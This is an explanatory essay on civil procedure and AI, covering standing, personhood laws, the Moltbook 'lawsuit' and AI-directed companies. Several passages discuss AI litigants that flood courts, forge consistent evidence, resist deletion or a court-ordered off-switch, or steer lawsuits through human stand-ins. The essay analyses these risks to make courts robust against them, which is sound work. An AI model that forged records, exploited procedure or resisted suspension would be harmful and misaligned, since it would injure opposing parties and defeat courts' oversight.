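# AI systems as litigants, and how court procedure could resist exploitation by AI

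## How a lawsuit works and where AI enters it

Civil procedure is the set of rules courts follow in disputes over contracts, property, injuries and money. The rules settle who may sue, how the other side learns of the suit, what evidence each side must hand over, who decides, and what happens when the loser will not pay. Legislators and judges wrote them for people and the organisations people run. Litigants and lawyers now use AI to write court papers, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes American federal judges who have used it to research case law and draft opinions. An AI party, meaning an AI system that sues or is sued in its own name, is still hypothetical, because no known legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Courts therefore already need to stay reliable when people bring very capable AI to a lawsuit, and they may one day have to decide what to do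 when an AI system is itself one of the sides.

### One claim from complaint to payment

Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, imagines a start-up whose founder hands the market research to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal with little or no supervision. The agent buys data that the seller never delivers. We can follow that dispute through a court by adding some invented details: the start-up is an Ohio company, the seller is a Texas company, and the start-up paid $90,000 in advance. The start-up sues in its own name, as companies do now, and the agent is only the software that placed the order.

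The start-up is the plaintiff, the side that sues, and the seller is the defendant. The plaintiff needs a court with jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. US federal courts take only certain kinds of civil case. One kind is a dispute between residents of different states over more than $75,000, according to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts. The start-up could therefore bring a $90,000 claim in federal court, but it would normally have to take a $20,000 claim to a state court.

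The suit begins with a complaint. In federal court, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the plaintiff's loss, how the seller caused it, why the court has jurisdiction and what the plaintiff wants, which here is either the data or the money. The plaintiff also pays a filing fee or, if unable to pay, asks the court to waive it.

The next step is service of process, the formal delivery of the complaint to the defendant. It exists so that nobody loses a case without a chance to answer it. Methods vary by country. According to *Civil Litigation*, a comparative guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, in Japan the court serves the papers through a special kind of mail, while in Canada the plaintiff must serve the defendant personally or by an approved alternative.

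The seller now has two options, which the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions* explains. The seller can file a motion, a request for a ruling, arguing that a legal principle defeats the claim. Or it can file an answer, which admits or denies each of the start-up's allegations and raises any defences, such as that the start-up waited too long to sue. Early motions are meant to dispose of claims that would fail even if everything in the complaint were true.

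If the claim survives, the parties move to discovery, the stage at which each side obtains information from the other before trial. The start-up will want the seller's delivery logs and internal emails. The seller may want the AI agent's own records of what it ordered. Either side can also take a deposition, in which a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath and a court reporter records the testimony. Under the federal rule, reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 26*, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged (privilege protects a client's talks with a lawyer, for example). Proportionality depends partly on the amount of money at stake and which side has better access to the information. Even with these limits, the Federal Judicial Center describes American discovery as complex and costly, since parties can ask for a great deal,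 oppose the other side's requests, and argue about both before the judge.

After discovery, either party may seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. The parties may also settle, and judges encourage them to. Most civil cases in the United States end before trial, through a motion or a settlement. Most lawsuits are therefore decided through written exchanges between the parties, which is where AI is strongest.

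A trial resolves the facts still in dispute. In a common-law country (the United States, England and the countries that inherited English legal methods), the plaintiff presents its case first, the defendant responds, and lawyers for each side question the other's witnesses. Then a judge or jury decides. The start-up, as plaintiff, has the burden of proof, which is the duty to convince the judge or jury. In an American civil case, it must show that its version is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. If the evidence on delivery is evenly balanced, the start-up loses. The standard is higher in civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe and Latin America, where the judge must be firmly convinced, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

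The judgment is the court's binding decision. It may order someone to pay money, authorize the seizure of property, or require someone to do or stop doing something. A losing party can appeal. Common-law appeal courts look for legal errors in the trial record and rarely take new evidence, so if a forged delivery log fools the trial court, the mistake may be hard to correct on appeal. Civil-law appeal courts are often willing to re-examine the facts. The last stage is enforcement, which is how the money is collected if the seller refuses to pay. The methods differ by country, but all of them need something to seize or someone to compel, and it is not obvious what either would be if the defendant were an AI system.

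### Who may bring the claim

The start-up's right to sue depends on three separate conditions, and an AI agent in the same position would have trouble meeting each of them.

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. It has never belonged only to human beings. *From Ships to Silicon* (Losey, 2025) mentions ships that people could sue, corporations, and more recently rivers. Capacity to sue is the legal ability to appear as a party in one's own name. A ten-year-old is a legal person but lacks full capacity, and generally needs an adult to conduct a lawsuit for them. Under the federal court rule reprinted in OpenJurist's *Title 28 USC Appendix IV*, an individual's capacity depends on the law of their home, and a corporation's depends on the law under which it was organised. For nearly all other parties, capacity depends on the law of the state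 where the court sits, and this would presumably apply to an AI agent.

Standing is a sufficient stake in the dispute. The Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2020) sets out the American test from the 1992 Supreme Court case. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, the injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a favourable decision must be likely to remedy it. In *Lujan*, the Court held that environmental groups lacked standing because their members hoped to see endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka again but had made no plans to travel. The start-up easily meets the test because it lost $90,000, the seller's failure to deliver caused the loss, and a refund would remedy it. A journalist who was outraged to read about the affair would have personhood and capacity but no standing. The AI agent that placed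 the order currently has neither personhood nor standing, as Kolt acknowledges.

### Who runs the case

The lawsuit described so far follows adversarial procedure, in which the parties gather and present the case and a neutral judge or jury decides it. The LSU Law Center compares the American judge to a referee. Lawyers may not lie, but they need not volunteer facts that hurt their client, and in most common-law countries judges are not allowed to look for facts that the parties left out.

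In inquisitorial procedure, the judge leads the case. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Pathways to Justice* (2025), which gives France and Italy as examples, describes a judge who frames the issues after discussion with the parties, questions the witnesses and gathers the evidence, while the lawyers react. Such a judge might decide which of the seller's logs to examine and invite an expert to read them. There would be no separate American-style discovery stage, and the trial would be a series of hearings rather than one continuous event.

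In practice, civil procedure mixes adversarial and inquisitorial elements. Jolowicz (2000), in *Adversarial and inquisitorial approaches to civil litigation*, argues that no system could be wholly one or the other. Even the most active judge depends on the parties to begin, because there is nothing to inquire into until somebody makes a claim against somebody else. Nor can a judge be entirely passive, since nothing in a lawsuit shows objectively who won and the judge has to think and ask questions to decide. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) also find the line blurred, and point to a tendency in common-law systems to give the judge more to do. The Federal Judicial Center notes that civil-law judges typically do not investigate civil cases independently, with China as an exception. They steer the evidence, but the parties still supply most of it.

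This difference of degree still affects where AI can do damage. The Bolch Judicial Institute considers the judge-led model less dependent on lawyers' skill and resources. If that is right, a party with a much better AI system should gain less from it in Milan than in Chicago, and should have fewer chances to overwhelm an opponent with requests. The drawback is that more depends on one judge and on whatever AI tools that judge relies on.

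### Four roles for AI in the same case

AI can turn up in the data dispute in four quite different positions, and arguments about "AI in court" often run them together.

An AI system could be a party, if the agent itself sued for the undelivered data or the seller sued the agent. It can be the tool or advocate of a human party, as when the start-up's founder has a chatbot write the complaint. It can be a source of evidence, such as the agent's order history, a machine-made record that somebody will have to show is accurate. It can also help the judge by summarising the filings or drafting the opinion. The last three roles are compatible with current law, but an AI system could be a party only if its legal status changed.

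Kolt divides the subject differently, by the roles AI agents play in law generally. They are subjects of law when they take actions that the law regulates. For example, an agent that scrapes websites in breach of their terms does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, whether or not any court can hold the agent liable. They are consumers of law when they use contracts and courts to get what they want, and the undelivered-data suit is one of Kolt's examples. They are producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret or apply it. Kolt cites real cases of this, including a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023.

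The two schemes partly overlap. In Kolt's scheme, an AI defendant is a subject of law, an AI plaintiff is a consumer of it, and an AI system that drafts a judge's opinion helps produce it. AI as a source of evidence has no obvious place in that scheme, perhaps because the article is about agents that act, which excludes evidence such as a log file. Kolt acknowledges mixing description with speculation. AI systems that help produce law already exist in a modest form, but an AI agent that sues on its own behalf does not, and would face obstacles of personhood and standing if it tried.

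### Four assumptions behind the rules

AI could strain the court system, even though that system has coped with corporations, photocopiers and email. The main reason is that many procedural rules work only because of facts about people that nobody thought to write down. Four of these facts matter most.

Legal drafting is expensive. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel 2025) puts the average American lawyer's rate at $292 an hour and the cost of a common dispute at between $2,754 and $6,370. These costs keep many good claims out of court, which Arbel regards as a serious injustice, but they also keep out bad ones. For example, companies that buy old consumer debts generally do not sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000. Cheap drafting with AI removes this barrier for everyone, and Arbel does not claim to know the net effect. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*,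 published on Schneier on Security, reports that filings are already flooding the courts. It lists courts among many institutions, from fiction magazines to academic journals, that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions.

The rules allow a party to send and oppose more requests, and file more motions, than any sensible person would want to. People hold back largely because of money, boredom and the wish to get on with their lives, which also push them to settle. These pressures don't restrain an AI system, but they still restrain a person opposing it. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns of an arms race in which legal tasks get cheaper and the parties do more of them to reach the same result. It cites a precedent in discovery, which digitisation could have made cheaper, but litigators exploited the surge of digital documents to drive up their opponents' costs. This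 precedent is only a partial guide, because it involves lawyers with better software rather than opponents that never tire, but it gives a reason to doubt that cheaper legal work will shorten lawsuits.

Court procedure also assumes that people fear punishment. An oath has force because lying under it is a crime, and a lawyer who deceives a court can lose the right to practise. Kolt lists three difficulties in applying such sanctions to AI agents. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that would cost them business. A sufficiently capable agent may be impossible to disable. And even if a court could threaten an agent with deletion, the threat might not deter it, since its motivations may be unlike those of a person or a company. This assumption holds up better than the others for now, because a person who can fear punishment stands behind almost every filing. It weakens when nobody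 can find that person, or when that person never read what the AI wrote.

People could always forge a single invoice, but forging two years of emails, logs and invoices that agree with one another took skill and time, and usually left mistakes for the other side to find. If the seller in the data dispute can use AI to generate a complete and consistent record of a delivery that never happened, the start-up's lawyer has far fewer mistakes to expose in cross-examination. Schneier on Security makes a useful distinction between using AI for help with writing, which rich people have always been able to buy and which is no problem in itself, and using it to make fraud easier, which is a problem.

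### What AI-resistant procedure has to achieve

Court procedure is AI-resistant if its outcomes and costs stay acceptable even when a participant uses very capable AI to exploit it. A court could meet this standard while allowing widespread AI use. Banning AI would not be enough if the court failed to detect violations.

Three measures define "acceptable" here. Accuracy is how often the court gets the facts and the law right. Cost is the money and time the case takes from the parties and the court, including the time others spend waiting in the queue. Fair access is whether someone with a good claim or defence can put it forward, whatever their wealth and whether or not they have a lawyer or a good AI system. Accuracy and cost are old concerns. *Title I. Scope of Rules; Form of Action (Rules 1-2)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026) reprints the opening rule of American federal civil procedure,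 under which courts and parties should seek the "just, speedy, and inexpensive determination" of every case.

*The Problem with Procedure* calls the goals of that rule deeply inconsistent. In the case of the missing data, more discovery would make the court likelier to learn whether the seller delivered, but it could also cost more than the $90,000 in dispute. A higher filing fee would discourage machine-written nonsense, but it would also discourage the poorest plaintiffs. If the court waived the fee for them, some of the nonsense would come back. Requiring a live witness for every exhibit would make forgery riskier, but a small company might not be able to spare the witness. Abramowicz (2026) observes that the legal system will have to adapt whether AI makes legal services relatively more expensive or cheaper, and that more expensive adjudication would reduce access to justice.

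Arbel thinks the worst trade-off could come about without anyone choosing it. When too many cases arrive, judges have tended to protect their time by changing the rules, such as by demanding stronger evidence or treating more injuries as too small to count. If AI causes the surge, people who can finally afford to bring a claim may find that fewer of their claims can succeed.

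## Whether an AI system can be a party

Suppose the AI agent in the data dispute, rather than the start-up, sues the Texas seller in its own name and asks a US federal court to order delivery of the data or payment of $90,000. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) notes that no court has yet granted an AI system personhood. Under existing American tests, the agent's claim fairly clearly fails at several points. A legislature could fix some of these problems with a single sentence, but others would require changes to property and contract law.

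### Injury, causation and redress

Article III of the US Constitution confines federal courts to real disputes, and the standing test in *Lujan* derives from it. The agent's case is weakest on injury, which *Lujan* defines as the invasion of a legally protected interest. Something that cannot hold legal interests cannot suffer such an injury. The $90,000 belonged to the start-up, and the agent has no bank account and no legal entitlement to the data it ordered.

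The agent could also plead that it was harmed because the missing data kept it from finishing its market research. That, at least, happened to the agent and not to its owner. But a judge would probably see the failed task as the start-up's loss, much as a broken delivery van is a loss to the firm that owns it.

Causation is fairly easy to show, since the seller took the money and sent nothing. Whether a court can redress the injury depends on the remedy. An award of money would not help a plaintiff that cannot own money, but an order to deliver the data would at least let the agent complete its task, so a careful drafter would ask for the data.

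The agent would also struggle to get a contract claim into federal court. The start-up can sue there because it and the seller are citizens of different states, but an AI agent is not a citizen of any state. The agent could try a state court instead, since Article III does not bind state courts and some of them apply looser standing rules. It would still need a legal right to enforce and the capacity to sue.

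### Whales, a macaque and permission to sue

Two animal cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, show why passing the constitutional test is not enough.

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins over the US Navy's use of low-frequency sonar. The court saw nothing in Article III to stop Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name. It pointed out that corporations, trusts, ships and infants already sue or defend in their own names, although none of them could present the case themselves. The suit still failed because the environmental statutes it relied on let a "person" sue, and the court found no sign that Congress had meant to include animals.

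*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia that had taken photographs of itself with a photographer's unattended camera. The campaign group PETA sued the photographer for copyright infringement on the monkey's behalf. The judges held that *Cetacean*, which they thought was wrong, obliged them to find constitutional standing, because the complaint alleged that Naruto owned the pictures and had lost money. But they dismissed the claim because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. Its references to an author's widow and children, for example, imply a human author.

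Congress decides by statute who may sue in federal court, within limits set by the Constitution. Under the reasoning in *Cetacean*, Congress could allow AI systems to sue but has not done so. This gives advocates of AI parties only limited support. The judges in *Naruto* doubted *Cetacean*, which may encourage a later court to overrule it, and courts elsewhere in the country need not follow it. The whales' injury was also easier to plead, because sonar can damage a whale's hearing whatever the law provides. Nobody has established that an AI system can be harmed in its own right.

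The data agent also has no right to enforce under the contract, which is between the start-up and the seller. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, make deals struck by software valid without treating the software as a person. When an algorithm errs, the law attributes the mistake to its user. Federal statutes would not help much either, because the general definition of "person" in the US Code includes companies, partnerships and individuals but does not mention machines.

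### Capacity and a next friend

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 17(b), an AI agent's capacity to sue would depend on the law of the state where the court sits. No state is known to give AI systems that capacity, and several have enacted statutes against recognising them as persons. This obstacle is legally simple to remove, since one state legislature could do it for every federal court in that state.

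Rule 17(c) allows a child or an "incompetent person" to sue through a next friend, someone who conducts the case for them without becoming a party. The word "person" excludes an AI agent. Courts also ask whether the real party is unable to appear, whether the next friend is truly dedicated to that party's interests, and usually whether the two have a significant relationship.

The *Naruto* judges held that PETA could not act as the monkey's next friend because it lacked the required relationship with him, and that in any case no animal could have a next friend unless Congress authorised it. They also suspected PETA of using the monkey for its own campaign. That suspicion would be stronger with an AI system, because the people closest to it are its developer and its user, and they may be the people it would need to sue. A campaign group would be independent of them but, like PETA, would have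 no real relationship with the system. The more capable the system is, the harder it also becomes to argue that it needs a next friend because it cannot speak for itself, especially if it writes better briefs than most lawyers.

### What the Thaler cases decided

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, had applied to register copyright in a picture, naming a system he called the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal. The judges relied on the Act's wording, which ties the length of copyright to the author's life and provides for the author's heirs. They did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. The decision does not establish that AI systems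 have no rights in US courts, though people sometimes cite Thaler's litigation as proof of that.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. According to the business news site Quartz, this left the human-authorship requirement standing, alongside a 2022 ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The Court does not endorse a decision or bind other courts by declining to review it. Congress could change the copyright and patent statutes.

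Neither step settles whether an AI system can sue. Thaler was the plaintiff throughout, so no court had to consider the machine's standing or capacity. Under the rulings, however, an AI system cannot be an author or inventor, so it cannot sue in either role over the theft of its work.

### Europe's electronic persons

The best-known attempt to make AI systems parties came from the European Parliament and mainly concerned them as defendants. In February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

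Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which may own nothing. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and stated in a new resolution on liability that AI systems have no legal personality. Europe has since relied on the liability of the people and companies that make and use AI.

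### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have gone further and legislated against AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" throughout its code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that had enacted or introduced such measures by June 2026, though it still lists Tennessee's as pending.

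Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to animals and parts of nature as well as to AI. The Utah sponsor, whom Kalantry interviewed, wanted the law to make clear that only humans are persons. Both states still had to allow for corporations, which Idaho did by preserving the status of every legal entity it recognised before 1 July 2022. Kalantry, who also opposes AI personhood, finds the sponsors' reasoning incoherent, because a theory that reserves personhood for genetic humans cannot explain why a company has it.

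Of the 2026 bills, Oklahoma's passed the House 94 to 2 in March but seems to have stalled since. The last step listed in LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026) is a referral on 1 April, and in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. Ohio's bill was still in its House committee according to the Ohio Legislature's page *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Its sponsor told Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, that people and companies must not shift their culpability to AI.

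Kentucky's proposal is the newest of these. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, was introducing it. The proposal focuses mainly on criminal law. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes it as holding that nobody should escape responsibility for a crime merely because they used AI to carry it out.

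These measures would affect a lawsuit differently, and Utah's is the clearest to test. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The statute defines a governmental entity to include a court, and legal personhood to cover both "rights and obligations". A Utah court that let the data agent sue would be recognising a right, and one that entered judgment against the agent would be recognising an obligation. The statute therefore blocks suits by or against the agent, but does not affect claims against the people or companies behind it.

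The words "nor recognize" may matter most, because they would stop Utah's courts from accepting legal personality that another state had given to AI systems. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably accept it, as they accept each other's companies. A federal court in Utah is not a Utah governmental entity, but under Rule 17(b) it would normally apply Utah law on capacity. If Congress gave AI systems a right to sue, federal law would prevail.

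Other states have taken different approaches. Tennessee's definition excludes AI from any statute that gives rights to or imposes duties on a "person". Its effect on claims based on judge-made law is less clear. The Missouri Senate bill described in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) would declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability, a provision aimed at suits against them. It would also bar them from owning property, which would remove most of what they might sue for.

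The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, sued to challenge Utah's law in January 2025. Its complaint, Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), argues that a legal person is anything that holds a legal right, so a ban on personhood removes judges' power to recognise rights at all and breaches the state constitution's separation of powers. State of Utah (2025) responds that the plaintiffs lack standing and that the issue is a political one. The case was still pending in June 2026. If it succeeds, Utah's judges would regain the power to decide whether an AI system can be a legal person, but they could still decide against it.

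### Personhood as a useful device

Few participants in this debate think today's chatbots should be able to be parties to lawsuits. They disagree about later systems and about the purpose of legal personhood. Chesterman separates instrumental reasons for granting personhood (it is useful, as it is for companies) from inherent ones (the entity deserves it).

The law professor Lawrence Solum set out the instrumental case in 1992 by asking whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing investments and paying the beneficiaries. One obvious objection is that a machine could not compensate anyone for a mistake. Solum proposed insurance as the answer. Another objection, according to Quartz, was that a trustee must sometimes use judgment when something unforeseen happens. That objection is much weaker now than it was in 1992. Solum told Kaste in 2026 that the law could recognise AI systems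 as "limited-purpose legal persons that can sue and be sued", and that this "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to". He would not hold today's models criminally liable, because they lack the capacities of a moral being.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most ambitious instrumental argument. To protect people, they would give contract, property and tort rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level systems that pursue long-term plans of their own. They expect such systems to have goals that conflict with ours by default, which would give each side a reason to strike first.

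Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans and AI systems each score 3 if they leave each other alone. If one attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker scores 5 and the victim 0. If both attack, each scores 1. Each side scores higher by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and score 1. Now suppose that trade adds 3 to each side's score when both are peaceful. Each side then scores 6 by staying peaceful with a peaceful partner and only 5 by attacking it. Peace is now stable once both sides expect it, although a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

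Large-scale trade requires promises that courts will enforce. An AI system that could not sue a defaulting buyer would have little reason to deliver first. *AI Rights for Human Safety* treats private law rights like this one as a prerequisite for any further regulation of AGI.

The argument is strongest where each side has something the other needs and neither can easily win a fight. It weakens if AI systems become so powerful that they would lose little by attacking, since the gains from trade may then not be enough to deter them. It also requires AI systems to trust that human courts will enforce contracts against humans and that legislatures will not later repeal the right. The argument does not apply to the data agent, which was working for the start-up and had no bargain of its own to protect.

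Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He rejects the comparison with companies because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings, while an AI person could shield the humans who built it. He would rather strengthen existing liability through traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for harm. Kalantry adds that insurance or a bond might not cover the damage, and that injured people would generally collect more from the developer. These objections are persuasive against allowing AI defendants but weaker against allowing AI plaintiffs, since an AI plaintiff might have a valid claim and no liabilities.

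### Personhood as something owed

Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, takes the inherent case for AI personhood seriously. Her 2024 essay *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* describes sentience in AI as a combination of solving new problems and being aware of oneself and one's place in the world. Quartz's account of the essay stresses its historical argument that the category of legal persons has changed repeatedly, that companies are paper fictions with more rights than any AI system, and that a judge will one day have to decide a petition claiming that an AI system has rights too. This is a good reason for courts to prepare, but it does not settle how the judge should rule. Forrest's definition of sentience is also open to the objection that a system might solve problems and describe itself accurately without feeling anything.

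Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, ask which of three options would keep the law coherent. The law could continue to treat every AI system as an object. It could create fictional persons, like companies, with standing to sue on behalf of an AI system. Or it could recognise some systems as non-fictional persons, which they call legal identity, with rights such as due process that a legislature could not simply withdraw. They find object status adequate for systems that existed in 2025, but tentatively prefer legal identity for at least some advanced, humanlike systems. Their example is people who come to treat companion robots as family and want to marry them or leave them an inheritance, which nobody can do with an object.

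Coherence may be too demanding a standard. The law already contains awkward categories, and a legislature could reasonably accept some inconsistency to keep control of powerful AI systems.

The opposing case centers on control. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for frontier AI would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They argue that humanlike rights must be grounded in consciousness, which the architecture of current neural networks makes unlikely. Even if a system were conscious, they argue, its consciousness would be the wrong kind to ground such rights, and they think the swarm-like nature of frontier AI makes this problem worse. They also oppose company-style personhood and recommend that natural persons stay in control. Hoel predicts that individuals, companies and AI systems themselves will push for AI personhood.

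Scientists might one day overturn the judgment about consciousness, but swarms are a more immediate problem for a court. A thousand copies of the data agent could run at once, and a developer could alter or merge them during the case. The court would need to know which copy had made the contract, which could settle the claim, and which would be bound if it lost. Forrest similarly asked Kaste how anyone could put on trial a model that is everywhere in the cloud. Alexander and colleagues would restrict personhood to "suitably individuated" systems, and so concede that many systems would not qualify.

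Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer the fear that giving AI systems rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous one. American courts already balance one party's rights against the safety of others. They conclude that this balancing would permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every safety-relevant scenario, if the switch suspends the system and preserves its stored state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a reasonable reading of how courts treat rights, but it assumes that somebody can still operate the switch, and a very capable litigant could contest each suspension.

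### The right to sue without the rest

A legislature unwilling to do all this might pass a statute that lets an AI agent sue in its own name and gives it no other rights. The data agent would then have capacity to sue, but it would still lose, because it has no contract to enforce and owned nothing that the seller took.

If a legislature lets an AI agent enforce contracts it has made, the agent must also be able to own property in order to keep any money it wins. The seller might counterclaim that the agent lied when it placed the order, or the court might order the agent to pay for wasting the time of the court and the other parties. An agent that can't be held liable in either case could impose costs on others without bearing any itself. Unless the law specifies which copies of the agent a judgment binds, another copy could also bring the same claim again.

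A right to sue is therefore useful only with contract and property rights, liability and a stable identity. It does not require the vote, free speech or protection from deletion. The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, calls almost exactly this bundle "thin" personhood, in contrast to the "thick" personhood of human citizens. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) likewise separates the question of AI rights from sentience and moral personhood.

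The law already makes partial grants of this kind. Rule 17(b) lets a partnership or unincorporated association sue to enforce a federal right even where state law gives it no capacity to sue. It is even easier to let something be sued without giving it other legal capacities. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the named defendant was the wine. Alexander and colleagues explain that such cases give the object no standing and only let a court decide who owns it.

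It is harder to say whether thin personhood would stay thin. The institute says the thin version given to companies stops short of free speech, but Quartz notes that the Supreme Court held in 2010 that the First Amendment protects corporate political spending. The judges based that ruling on the rights of the people who make up a company. That reasoning would not apply directly to an AI system, which has no such members, but the ruling shows that a legislature does not fully control how a legal status grows once it has created it.

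A human representative would avoid most of these difficulties. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, mentions that Utah already has a pet trust statute, which ensures that money set aside for an animal's care is used for that purpose. The law could similarly allow a trustee to hold property for an AI system's use and sue to protect it. The court would have a person to question and, if necessary, punish. This arrangement would be enough for almost every purpose except Salib and Goldstein's, and even they might accept it if the AI system could choose and replace the trustee.

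### The Moltbook "lawsuit"

In early 2026, an AI agent briefly appeared to have filed a lawsuit. The agent was on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans watch, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* says the agent "filed a lawsuit" against its owner for emotional distress and unpaid overtime from debugging code around the clock, but later describes the document as a legal threat that the agent posted on the site. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* refers to "what appeared to be a lawsuit" and dismisses it as a stunt because an agent has no personhood. Neither article names a court or the person who filed.

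People had a financial reason to make such a case appear. A prediction market offered bets on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human in a US court by 28 February, according to terms reproduced by the tracking site Struct. A filing was enough for "Yes" to win, even if a judge dismissed the case immediately, and a human could openly file it on the agent's behalf. Someone who bought "Yes" shares at 20 cents and then paid a court's filing fee would have made 80 cents a share before the fee. About 1,400 traders took part, and the last trades put "Yes" at 99.9 cents. Traders were evidently confident that a qualifying document existed, but the price isn't evidence of who wrote it.

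Moltbook's own records would not have shown who wrote the complaint. The security firm Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, and that the site had no way to tell an AI agent from a human with a script (Fortune, 2026). A second Fortune report (2026) added that a Wiz researcher had obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent there. No public evidence establishes whether the agent composed the complaint by itself, its owner told it to, or a stranger wrote it. If any paper did reach a courthouse, the most likely explanation is that a person decided to send it.

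## Litigation through companies and human stand-ins

An AI system with no rights of its own can direct a lawsuit if somebody who has those rights follows its advice. In the data dispute, that could be the start-up itself, if the founder has stopped making the decisions. It could also be a person whom the agent pays or persuades to sue, or a friendly company that takes over the $90,000 claim. The court would see any of them as an ordinary plaintiff.

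### A company that takes its orders from software

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American business form whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. The members write an operating agreement, and state law lets them arrange the management almost however they like. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University whose book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) Kolt cites, argues that this freedom lets a person put a company under the control of software. In his scheme, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that obliges the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and gives the company some money. The person then resigns, and the company continues with no members.

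The resignation is the difficult step because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule because it is not on the Act's list of protected provisions. As a fallback, he suggests two companies that are each the sole member of the other, so that neither is ever without a member.

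Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would read the statute this way. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it would be odd for it to keep governing a company that has none. Legislators who let owners vary the default rules presumably did not intend to allow companies without owners. The pair of companies fits the wording better, but a judge might treat it as a sham. No court is known to have decided the question. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks competition between states may matter more than how courts interpret the statute. States earn fees by registering companies and generally recognise companies registered in other states, so one permissive state could be enough for such companies to operate across the country.

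The critics probably have the better reading of the 90-day rule, but this matters little for litigation because the founder does not have to resign. The founder can remain the sole member, read nothing, and tell the company's lawyer to follow the software's instructions. The result is nearly the same, and company law does little to prevent it. Keeping the member also helps in federal court. An LLC takes its citizenship from its members, so one without members would struggle to show that it and the Texas seller are citizens of different states.

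The state laws against AI personhood do not clearly prevent AI systems from litigating through companies. *The Personhood Predicament*, by Forrest and Caravello, describes a corporation whose only asset and only means of acting is an AI model. The corporation would be a legal person even in a state where the model could not be one. Ohio's stalled bill would address this more directly by barring AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

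### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei of Argentina wants to give AI-run companies official status. In June 2026 he promoted "non-human corporations" in a *Financial Times* article that, as Futurism reports, also called for keeping AI unregulated. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the proposed entity as one run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional.

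The draft law is more limited. Article 1 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's proposed replacement for the 1972 companies law, requires a company to have one or more persons as members. A member can be another company, so there may be several companies between a company and its human owners, but an AI system cannot be a member. Article 14 creates the "automated company", which still has owners but pursues its business through algorithms or AI agents without needing employees for its ordinary operations. It must put "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

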